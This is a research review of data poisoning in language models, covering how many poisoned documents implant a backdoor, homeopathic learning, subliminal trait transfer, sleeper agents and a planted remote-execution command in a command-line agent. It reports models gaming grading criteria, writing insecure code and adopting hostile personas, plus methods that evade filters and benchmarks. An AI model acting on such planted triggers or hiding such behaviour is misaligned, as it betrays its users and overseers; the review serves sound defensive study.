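*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made the poison work. Neither the view that the number of poisoned documents decides nor the view that their share decides allows for this. The researchers instructed a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in reply to prompts without the name, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the name was present and none when it was absent. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of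 steps had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Lists of numbers and the name always appear together, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists without the name settle the question. A simple statistical model of this gives

strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. No amount of clean data can raise it above 0.77, and with only 500 poisoned examples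 the limit is 0.25. In this model the count sets a ceiling, and the clean data determines how close the backdoor gets to it.

The experiments partly fit this picture. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the switch to German. Unrelated clean data, such as general instructions, did not help. But when poisoned examples became so sparse that a batch contained less than one on average, further clean data weakened the effect again, which the formula doesn't predict. Poisoned documents are nearly always that sparse in pretraining, so this result may not carry over to it.

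The main experiment is also unusual because the poisoned examples never show the behaviour they teach. The same pattern appeared, however, when the examples were obsolete bird names and the model learned to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. With the number of poisoned examples fixed at 600, adding 20,000 clean ones raised the rate of such answers from at most 10% to 71.9%. This is a smaller problem for the count view than for the share view, which predicts that the rate would fall. But it means that a number of poisoned examples too small to implant a behaviour in one dataset may be enough in a larger one.

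### Where 250 documents were not enough

Two sets of poisoned examples of the same size can differ greatly in effect. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) reports three backdoor experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack's success rate still ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on the choice of poisoned examples. Most experiments pick these examples at random, so the number they find applies to typical examples, and a careful attacker may need far fewer.

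The behaviours in the main experiments were also simple. Souly and colleagues tested the constant count in pretraining only for gibberish and a change of language, although *The 'Sure' Trap* and other later papers cite it as a general regularity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that experiments with a gibberish backdoor or a 13-billion-parameter model cannot establish that 250 documents would implant a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model, which would be far larger.

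Hu and colleagues have since tried using 250 documents to implant a harder behaviour, in which an agent carries out one planted action. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on compute-optimal corpora and then put them through full post-training. The attack never succeeded at any size, even with 32 attempts at each request. However, their documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them came to only about 50,000 tokens. They also tested these models only after post-training, so the backdoor may have formed and then disappeared.

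With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The rates should be similar if the number of poisoned documents decides success, and should fall steadily if their share of the corpus does, since that share was 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01%. The results match neither pattern, but each rate comes from a single run, and in the same researchers' main experiment three runs of the largest model with identical settings ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Finding out whether this behaviour also has a constant threshold, and where it lies, would take several runs at each of many different numbers of poisoned documents.

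## Why some behaviours need few documents and others many

Gu and colleagues' model learned almost nothing from about 3,000 exposures to each invented biography, while Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to implant a backdoor. Both results look sound, so the difference probably lies in what a model has to learn from the documents, or in what it learns about the same thing from the rest of its training data.

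### Competition, contradiction and repetition

The simplest explanation is the number of things to learn. A backdoor is one association, while the biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, which compete with web text for the model's limited capacity. Gu and colleagues tested this by discarding some of the biographies, and a model could then learn many of the rest. The equivalent test for backdoors would plant one trigger, then a hundred, then ten thousand, with a different response and the same number of documents for each trigger. Clarke and colleagues came closest, on a very small scale, when one of their fine-tuned models learned five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language.

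The number of documents needed may also depend on whether clean data contradicts the behaviour. Clean data contradicts false claims and unusual opinions, but hardly ever a behaviour tied to a rare trigger. Some fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) needed only a small, constant number of poisoned examples to put backdoors into a safety classifier, whatever the size of the training set. By contrast, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) implanted a liking for Catholicism that needed no trigger, and its strength depended on the share of training data that was poisoned.

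The last explanation is repetition. Poisoned documents all train a model on the same link, while 250 biographies of different people give it only one document about each person.

Only competition for capacity can explain the failure with the biographies. No web page contains a conflicting birthplace for an invented person, and 3,000 exposures is too many for a lack of repetition to be the cause. Competition might also explain why the models in *Hubble* recalled inserted texts less well after training on a larger corpus, but the runs that varied the timing of the insertions suggest forgetting instead. Competition and contradiction have little effect on a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the effect of forgetting is less certain.

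### A classifier with one feature

A very small model shows why contradiction makes such a difference. Let x be 1 when the trigger is in the input and 0 when it is not. The model gives the implanted behaviour the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w × x)))

where b sets how often the behaviour appears anyway, and w is the trigger's weight. Each training example changes the weight by

change in w = learning rate × (y − p) × x

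where y is 1 if the example shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. In a clean example without the trigger, x is 0, so the change is exactly 0. A million such examples leave w where it was.

Suppose that the behaviour starts with a probability of 0.01%, that clean data holds b at that level, and that the learning rate is 0.1. With the trigger present, the probability is about 1.5% after 50 poisoned examples, just under 50% after 100, about 80% after 150 and 93% after 250. The amount of clean data between them makes no difference. (The learning rate is arbitrary, so only the shape of the curve means anything.)

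Now take a behaviour that could turn up in any relevant answer, such as naming one religion as the best. Here x is 1 in every relevant example, clean or poisoned. The n poisoned examples push w up and the m clean ones pull it down, and training settles where the two cancel:

n × (1 − p) = m × p, so p = n / (n + m)

This is the poisoned share of the relevant examples. The count view and the share view are then two cases of one rule, that clean data dilutes the poison only if it contains the feature the poison uses.

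The rule also covers triggers that occur naturally, but rarely. Suppose a trigger appears in one document in ten million. The 170 million documents of a 260-billion-token corpus would contain about 17 contrary examples, and 250 poisoned documents would give a probability of 94%. A corpus of ten billion documents would contain about 1,000 contrary examples, and the probability would fall to 20%. An attack with this trigger would look independent of corpus size at first, but would start to fail as the corpus grew.

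The sketch's main weakness is that a language model does not keep a separate weight for every trigger, so clean text can disturb the link even when the trigger is absent. Developers also commonly shrink all the parameters slightly at each training step, which would reduce w without new poisoned examples. Planting triggers with different natural frequencies in the same corpus would show how well the rule applies to language models.

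### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data without the trigger doesn't change the trigger's weight in the classifier, but Clarke and colleagues found that it can increase that weight in a model with more than one feature. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience in which dilution supposedly strengthens a remedy. Their experiment on switching to German is one example, and another concerns misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions.

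The experiment used inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that openly asks for an unwanted behaviour. They hope the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and not show it otherwise. Each poisoned example paired such an instruction with a small task in which an assistant gamed the stated grading criterion. In the clean examples, the model answered similar tasks in its own way under an ordinary instruction.

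Clarke and colleagues used 970 examples in every training set. After training on poisoned examples alone, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%, though it was only 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. These figures use the highest rate each run reached during training, so they may overstate the effect somewhat.

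The kind of clean data mattered a good deal, as the table shows.

| Examples added to 194 poisoned ones | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematical word problems | 6.0% |
| More poisoned examples | 6.7% |

The mechanism is clearest in an image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network also trained on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. It could fit this data by ignoring the patch and classifying every 0 to 4 as a 7. When the researchers put the patch on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, the network classified it as a 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch ruled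 out this shortcut and raised the rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

In the regression model that Clarke and colleagues propose, the task and the trigger are two features that could each account for the behaviour. Training favours small weights, and the solution with the smallest weights divides the credit according to the square of each feature's size:

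credit to the trigger = t² / (t² + T²)

where t is the size of the trigger feature and T that of the task feature. If the task feature is five times as large, which is plausible when the trigger is only a name, the trigger gets 1/26 of the credit, or about 4%. In an ordinary conversation the task feature is missing, so the trigger has almost no effect. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which pushes the task's weight towards zero. The trigger's weight then has to grow to account for the poisoned examples.

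The account fits several of their other results. When they removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment, the model never answered in German. But a fixed penalty on large weights is only a stand-in for what happens in training, and the choice of training algorithm mattered in ways the regression does not cover. With plain gradient descent, the smaller of their two language models did not learn the German backdoor at all. The regression also fails to predict that enough poisoned examples can work alone, as 50,000 or more did for this smaller model.

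Homeopathic learning has so far been shown only in small models, on datasets the researchers constructed. The language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the runs trained adapters instead of the whole model. None involved pretraining, where the effect may matter less because ordinary web text already contrasts with most poisoned documents. Clean data also does not always help implant a behaviour. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on passing traits between models in which making a quarter of the data clean nearly eliminated the transfer. Clean data seems to help a backdoor when it makes clear which feature goes with the behaviour, and to weaken a planted trait when it contains examples of the opposite.

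### False medical claims

In the best-known experiment on false claims, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles.

Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 10% of answers were harmful when misinformation made up 0.01% of the data, and over 7% when it made up 0.001%. Cutting the misinformation tenfold reduced harmful answers by only about a third. The effect of the misinformation must have fallen by more than that, because a model trained without it also gives some harmful answers. The number of misinformation articles and their share of the data fell together, so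 the result does not show which of the two matters more.

The researchers nevertheless scaled by share. They estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many for a corpus 20 times as large. If only the count matters, 2,000 would still be enough. Scaling by share seems the better guess for this behaviour, because it has no trigger and clean text contradicts it. Kowatek gives an average of well over 200,000 mentions for each of the 60 medical topics the researchers considered, so if vaccines are typical, genuine mentions outnumbered the false articles by about a hundred to one. A larger corpus would contain more genuine mentions.

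NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where Oermann works, adds that standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Training a model on a false claim about vaccines changes its answers about vaccines, but some small, narrow training sets change a model's behaviour on nearly every subject. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an account of an experiment with 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a favourite composer. Each fact was harmless and fitted many people, but together they matched Hitler. A model fine-tuned on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

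Poisoned examples can implant a behaviour even when they are a small share of the training data as well as few in number. According to Clarke and colleagues, in a version with a trigger, the researchers mixed 90 poisoned examples with 3,000 harmless ones that the model had written itself, so the poison was 2.9% of the data. The persona still appeared, but only with the trigger. Without the harmless examples, it also appeared when the trigger was absent, so the clean data limited where the behaviour appeared but did not weaken it.

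Ninety examples are too few to teach a model about Hitler. They probably worked because the model had learned about him in pretraining and could already imitate him, so fine-tuning only had to make that persona more likely. If so, the number of examples needed depends more on what the model already knows than on how broad the change looks. The same researchers found that training on outdated bird names gave GPT-4.1 a strong 19th-century persona but had a much weaker effect on open models.

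Clarke and colleagues produced much milder misalignment with 194 poisoned examples out of 970, affecting 15.7% of answers when the trigger was present. They also trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on every prompt. Adding a trigger and ordinary instruction data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have detected it in the model trained without these additions but not in the one trained with them.

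### Traits that the documents do not display

In most poisoning experiments, a reader who knew what to look for could find the behaviour in the documents. But a behaviour can also spread through documents that do not show it. In the original version of this effect, which Anthropic calls subliminal learning, a preference for owls passes from one model to another through lists of numbers. This happens only if both models started from the same base model.

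Draganov and colleagues transferred a preference between models from different families. They instructed one model to love a target, such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer general requests briefly. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, but models from other families still favoured the target after fine-tuning on them. In one test, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of its answers to questions about its favourites, while models trained on a clean version of the dataset almost never did.

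Further filtering barely helped. When another model received a full description of the attack and removed suspicious examples, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism 66% of the time. When a model reworded every answer, it did so 44% of the time. But the strength of the effect was hard to predict, and three other models trained on datasets of 20,000 examples gave very different results.

| Model | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
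|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 96% | 12% |

Draganov and colleagues conclude that this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. But their follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), reports no effect from a dataset that was half poisoned answers to open-ended requests and half clean examples. If the two mixtures, each 40% poisoned, also did almost nothing, they would look equally effective whether share or number mattered.

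In the same experiments, training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, with no clean data, made the model name Catholicism more than half the time. Mixing in an equal amount of clean data removed the effect. A reader of the post suggested the explanation given above for the classifier, that every clean answer counteracts a general preference, but clean answers without a backdoor's rare trigger do not counteract the backdoor.

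The choice of requests mattered too. When the 5,000 poisoned answers replied to moderately open-ended requests, the model named Catholicism less than 20% of the time, although the number of poisoned answers and their share of the data had not changed. More open-ended requests may give the model writing the answers more room to express its preference. The researchers also altered a model's internal activity to make it favour a target. Even though its answers often showed the preference openly, training on them mostly had a weaker effect. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) presented a method that can identify the planted trait from these datasets.

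In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar in pretraining, to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They wanted a model to learn a secret response to a secret prompt without either appearing in the corpus. Their method, which they call indirect data poisoning, was to search for other text that would move the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response.

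A model with 360 million parameters learned the secret responses when the crafted text made up only 0.003% of its 5 billion training tokens, or about 290 sequences of 512 tokens, including repeats. A smaller test still worked at 0.001%. The standard for success was low, though. A secret response counted as learned if it was among the model's 20 most probable next tokens, which happens by chance about once in 2,500 tries. That is enough to prove that a model trained on a dataset, but it does not mean that the model would normally produce the response. Planting the secret openly worked better. The crafted text also looked like nonsense, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it.

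The next table lists these results alongside those for the gibberish backdoor. Each experiment defined success differently, and only the gibberish experiment tested for the minimum number of documents, so the table's order does not rank the behaviours by difficulty.

| Behaviour | Stage | Poisoned documents or examples | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens |
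| Secret response absent from the corpus | Pretraining | about 290 | 0.003% of tokens |
| False claims about vaccines | Pretraining | 2,000 | 0.001% of tokens |
| Hitler persona after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 90 | 2.9% of examples |
| Misalignment under an inoculation prompt | Fine-tuning | 194 | 20% of examples |
| Liking for Catholicism | Fine-tuning | 5,000 | 100% of examples |

The counts differ by a factor of about 55 and the shares by a factor of more than 600,000. Most of the difference in share arises because fine-tuning uses much less data. But the liking for Catholicism disappeared when clean data was half of the mixture, while the persona with a trigger survived when clean data was 97% of it, which is roughly what the classifier predicts.

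### Whether 250 documents suffice only for trivial behaviours

Critics doubt that the 250-document figure is a good guide to dangerous behaviour, because it comes from training models to produce gibberish, which is about the easiest thing to ask of a language model. Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Some later experiments support the critics, since Pallakonda and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found that 250 poisoned examples or documents were too few to implant the agent backdoors they tried.

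However, some behaviours that look complex to a person are easy to train. The Hitler persona affects answers on many subjects, yet it took only 90 examples. Making a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger is a more serious attack than making it produce gibberish, but Souly and colleagues found that it also takes a near-constant number of examples, though only in fine-tuning. The number needed seems to depend on whether the model can already produce the behaviour. If it can, the documents only need to teach it when to do so.

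Draganov and colleagues frame the problem as a relation between the "mass" of the poison and the "sophistication" of the behaviour, and they admit that nobody has a good measure of either. A reader objected that sophistication also depends on the model. If a model is unable to scheme, no amount of poison will make it scheme for an attacker. In an experiment on such a model, the attack would fail however many poisoned documents were used, and researchers could mistake the model's lack of ability for resistance to poisoning.

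The objection also combines two claims that need separate tests. The first, that harder behaviours take more documents, is consistent with the count view. The second, that the number needed for such behaviours grows with the corpus, contradicts it. If a behaviour took 5,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, regardless of corpus size, the poison would make up only about 0.00006% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

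A good test would plant several behaviours with the same trigger in the same model, such as producing gibberish, changing language, stating a false fact and taking an action as an agent. The researchers would first check that the model could learn each behaviour from concentrated training. They would then test closely spaced document counts, with several random seeds, to find the smallest number that worked for each behaviour, and repeat the search with perhaps 20 times as much clean data. The documents would need to be equally long and either all state a rule or all demonstrate the behaviour, because Hu and colleagues' results also depended on which of these the documents did.

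If the minimum number of documents varied only with the behaviour, the critics would be right about the figure of 250, but the count view would stand. If adding clean data raised the minimum for the false fact but not for the triggered behaviours, the best explanation would be that the clean data contradicted the false fact. If it raised the minimum for every behaviour, even with a trigger that never appeared in the clean text, the likely cause would be forgetting, and the near-constant count would hold only over a limited range of corpus sizes.

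## Whether an implanted behaviour survives later training

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor on pretrained models, which few people use directly. Developers normally post-train a model before release, so a planted behaviour must survive this to reach most users. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the faint trace of a document seen once survived post-training. Nothing in that training worked against the trace, however, whereas a developer may specifically train a model not to show a planted behaviour.

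### Three attacks that lasted and one that did not

Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiment that poisoned pretraining data and then tested the finished assistant. Their models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe conversations, then preference training on the same data. They called an attack persistent if the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones after post-training.

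| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, including private instructions | Yes | All but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or giving a false answer to a factual comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

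The test for the last behaviour was lenient. The researchers gave the model two answers and checked which it rated more probable, so a small shift in probability could change the result even if the model would rarely generate the planted answer on its own.

The attack on safety training failed, but when the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text with hints of unsafe content, while clean models answered normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, because they were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models. Post-training may therefore have left part of the backdoor in place.

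The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned as with 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%.

### Sleeper agents

The failed attack seemed to conflict with the best-known research on backdoors that survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one of two backdoors into Claude models. One made the model repeat a hostile phrase, and the other made it write code with security flaws. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models.

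The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on a large amount of poisoned data, not from a few documents in pretraining. The paper therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, but it does not show how many documents are needed to create one that lasts.

The result is also hard to reproduce. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce it with the hostile phrase and two open Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The researchers trained each backdoor on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, and the backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in every model. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in a pirate's voice.

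The table shows the results. In some versions, the normal answers in the backdoor's training data came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. *Sleeper Agents* had found that this made backdoors more durable. The optimizer is the algorithm that uses gradients to update the parameters.

| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
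|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The scratchpad made backdoors less durable here, the opposite of the original finding. The most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that fine-tuning removes backdoors less easily from small models than from large ones. They add that other replications with small models suggest the opposite, and that *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only when the safety training was reinforcement learning, so its finding about size may not apply to supervised fine-tuning.

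Some of the backdoors that seemed to have been removed later came back. One returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested at the wrong moment would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. The speed of removal also depended heavily on the learning rate. At one setting, pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that learning rate it took more than ten times as many. The faster setting was higher than is normal for models of this size, and the training substantially damaged the models' other abilities.

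### Slow decay and quick correction

Souly and colleagues tested how well their backdoors lasted through further pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning aimed at the behaviour.

The first test used Pythia with the backdoor that makes it switch to German. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, pretraining continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The success rate right after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

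In another run, they trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then on clean text for the remaining steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of the clean text lowered it by about the same amount. The poisoned model at first also reacted to some near-triggers, but after some clean training it reacted only to the real trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

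Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the behaviour more. In the Llama runs where all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

Corrective training weakened the backdoors fastest. The researchers treated answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and simulated safety training with German questions paired with English answers. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples sharply weakened both backdoors, and 100 cut the success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the rate almost to zero, with or without a round of general instruction training first. Weakening the GPT-3.5 backdoors thus took about as many examples as implanting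 them, or fewer.

The corrective examples opposed the behaviour without using the trigger. An extension of the earlier one-feature classifier shows how that can work. Let the probability of a German answer be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w × x + u × z)))

where x is 1 if the trigger is present, z is 1 if the question is in German, and w and u are the weights of these two features. As before, examples without the trigger cannot change w. They can still lower b, the general tendency to answer in German, and that weakens the backdoor because the result depends on b and w together.

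How fast b falls depends on how large the model's errors are. Suppose that the model answers English questions in German 0.01% of the time without the trigger and 93% of the time with it. Cutting the 93% to 30% requires lowering b by about 3.4. At a learning rate of 0.1, that takes about 3 million ordinary English examples, because the model already avoids German there and has almost nothing to correct. If it normally answers 95% of German questions in German, about 290 corrective examples have the same effect. (The learning rate is arbitrary, but the ratio between the two numbers does not depend on it.)

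This suggests that post-training removes a planted behaviour quickly if the training includes situations in which the model would show that behaviour anyway. Safety training contains many harmful requests, which a model may comply with even without a trigger, but nothing in ordinary post-training would lead it to produce gibberish. The sketch would therefore predict what Zhang and colleagues found for these two attacks. In the sketch, w also stays intact, so a backdoor could return if later training raised b again, much as the pirate models' backdoors did. But the sketch omits the general disruption of shared parameters by further training, which probably erased the Llama backdoor over 100,000 ordinary examples.

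### A planted action in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent that turns requests into computer commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiment, about 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. The planted behaviour was to produce one fixed command that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine.

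Post-training used clean data and followed the outline of the Olmo 3 recipe. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands. They then went through preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking type of file path that could appear in a user's own request. They also compared two kinds of document. One stated a rule linking the trigger to the command, and the other demonstrated the rule in sample conversations.

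The next table gives the results for documents that state the rule, after all post-training. Each figure is an average over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. The researchers made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 requests. On their main measure, a request is a success if at least one attempt contained the planted command.

| Trigger | Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
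|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) | 1.8% |

The measure based on 32 attempts suits an attacker who can try many times, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger repeatedly. It is less informative about a single encounter. The largest model produced the planted command in about half of attempts with the ordinary trigger, but in fewer than one in fifty with the rare one.

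The two columns also show that the rare trigger's successes were concentrated in a minority of requests, which set off the backdoor in about one attempt in six. The other requests never set it off. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of success, around 40% of requests would set off the backdoor at least once, four times the measured figure.

The backdoor was specific to the trigger. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on matching tasks without the trigger. The backdoor worked equally well for file paths in the poisoned documents and for new ones, so the model had learned a general pattern. On standard tests of ability, poisoned and clean models of the same size scored within a point of each other after pretraining.

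Average success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same corpus with the same amount of poison, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain the rise. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. However, the results of individual runs overlap considerably across sizes, except for the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after fine-tuning when the planted behaviour was a preference between companies.

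The two triggers came with different kinds of request, so part of the gap between them may come from how well the planted command suited the request. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where a command like the planted one is a fairly natural response. The rare trigger appeared with unrelated tasks, after the researchers had removed requests for downloads or installation.

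Documents that stated the rule worked far better than documents that demonstrated it. In the largest model, demonstrations gave a success rate of 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, even with 32 attempts. The researchers suggest, though they did not test this directly, that demonstrations teach a pattern of response that clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while stated rules teach something closer to a belief, which those conversations never correct. The documents that stated the rule were also written in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, so greater variety may have helped.

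### Which stages do the removing

The backdoor's measured success rate in this experiment rose during post-training, probably because the test understated the backdoor's strength beforehand. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with single runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format that the test uses, so it cannot show what it has picked up. It is therefore unknown how strong the backdoor was before post-training, or what fraction of it survived.

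Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, did have a starting figure. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three coding models that could already follow instructions, then used clean data to train the models to fix software.

| Parameters | Success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
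|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 tests with one attempt each, so a one-point change could easily be chance. In a second set of tests, with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. Reinforcement learning's small effect makes sense because it rewards or penalizes what the model does during training. If the trigger never comes up, the model never shows the behaviour and so loses no reward for it.

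The evidence is mixed on whether preference training deactivates an implanted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used fine-tuning to implant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor, and the model's answers looked alike with and without the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' agents, preference training had almost no effect.

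Both experiments took their preference data from the same public collection of conversations about harmful requests. That data discourages complying with such requests but has nothing to do with running a command on a computer. The models and training settings also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the results fit the idea that later training removes the behaviours it addresses, and that a clean dataset offers little protection against others.

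### From 250 documents to 500,000

The number of documents known to work before post-training is far smaller than the numbers known to work after it. The table lists the results most relevant to this gap. The agent figures are for the 4-billion-parameter model and documents that state the rule.

| Behaviour | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Post-training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | None | Works at every size tested |
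| Gibberish | At least 3,000 | 1 million | Fine-tuning and preference training | Clearly persists |
| Agent action, ordinary trigger | 250 | 50,000 | All three stages | 0.0% in 32 attempts |
| Agent action, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | All three stages | 1.4% in 32 attempts, 0.07% per attempt |
| Agent action, ordinary trigger | 500,000 | 100 million | All three stages | 92.7% in 32 attempts, 50.9% per attempt |

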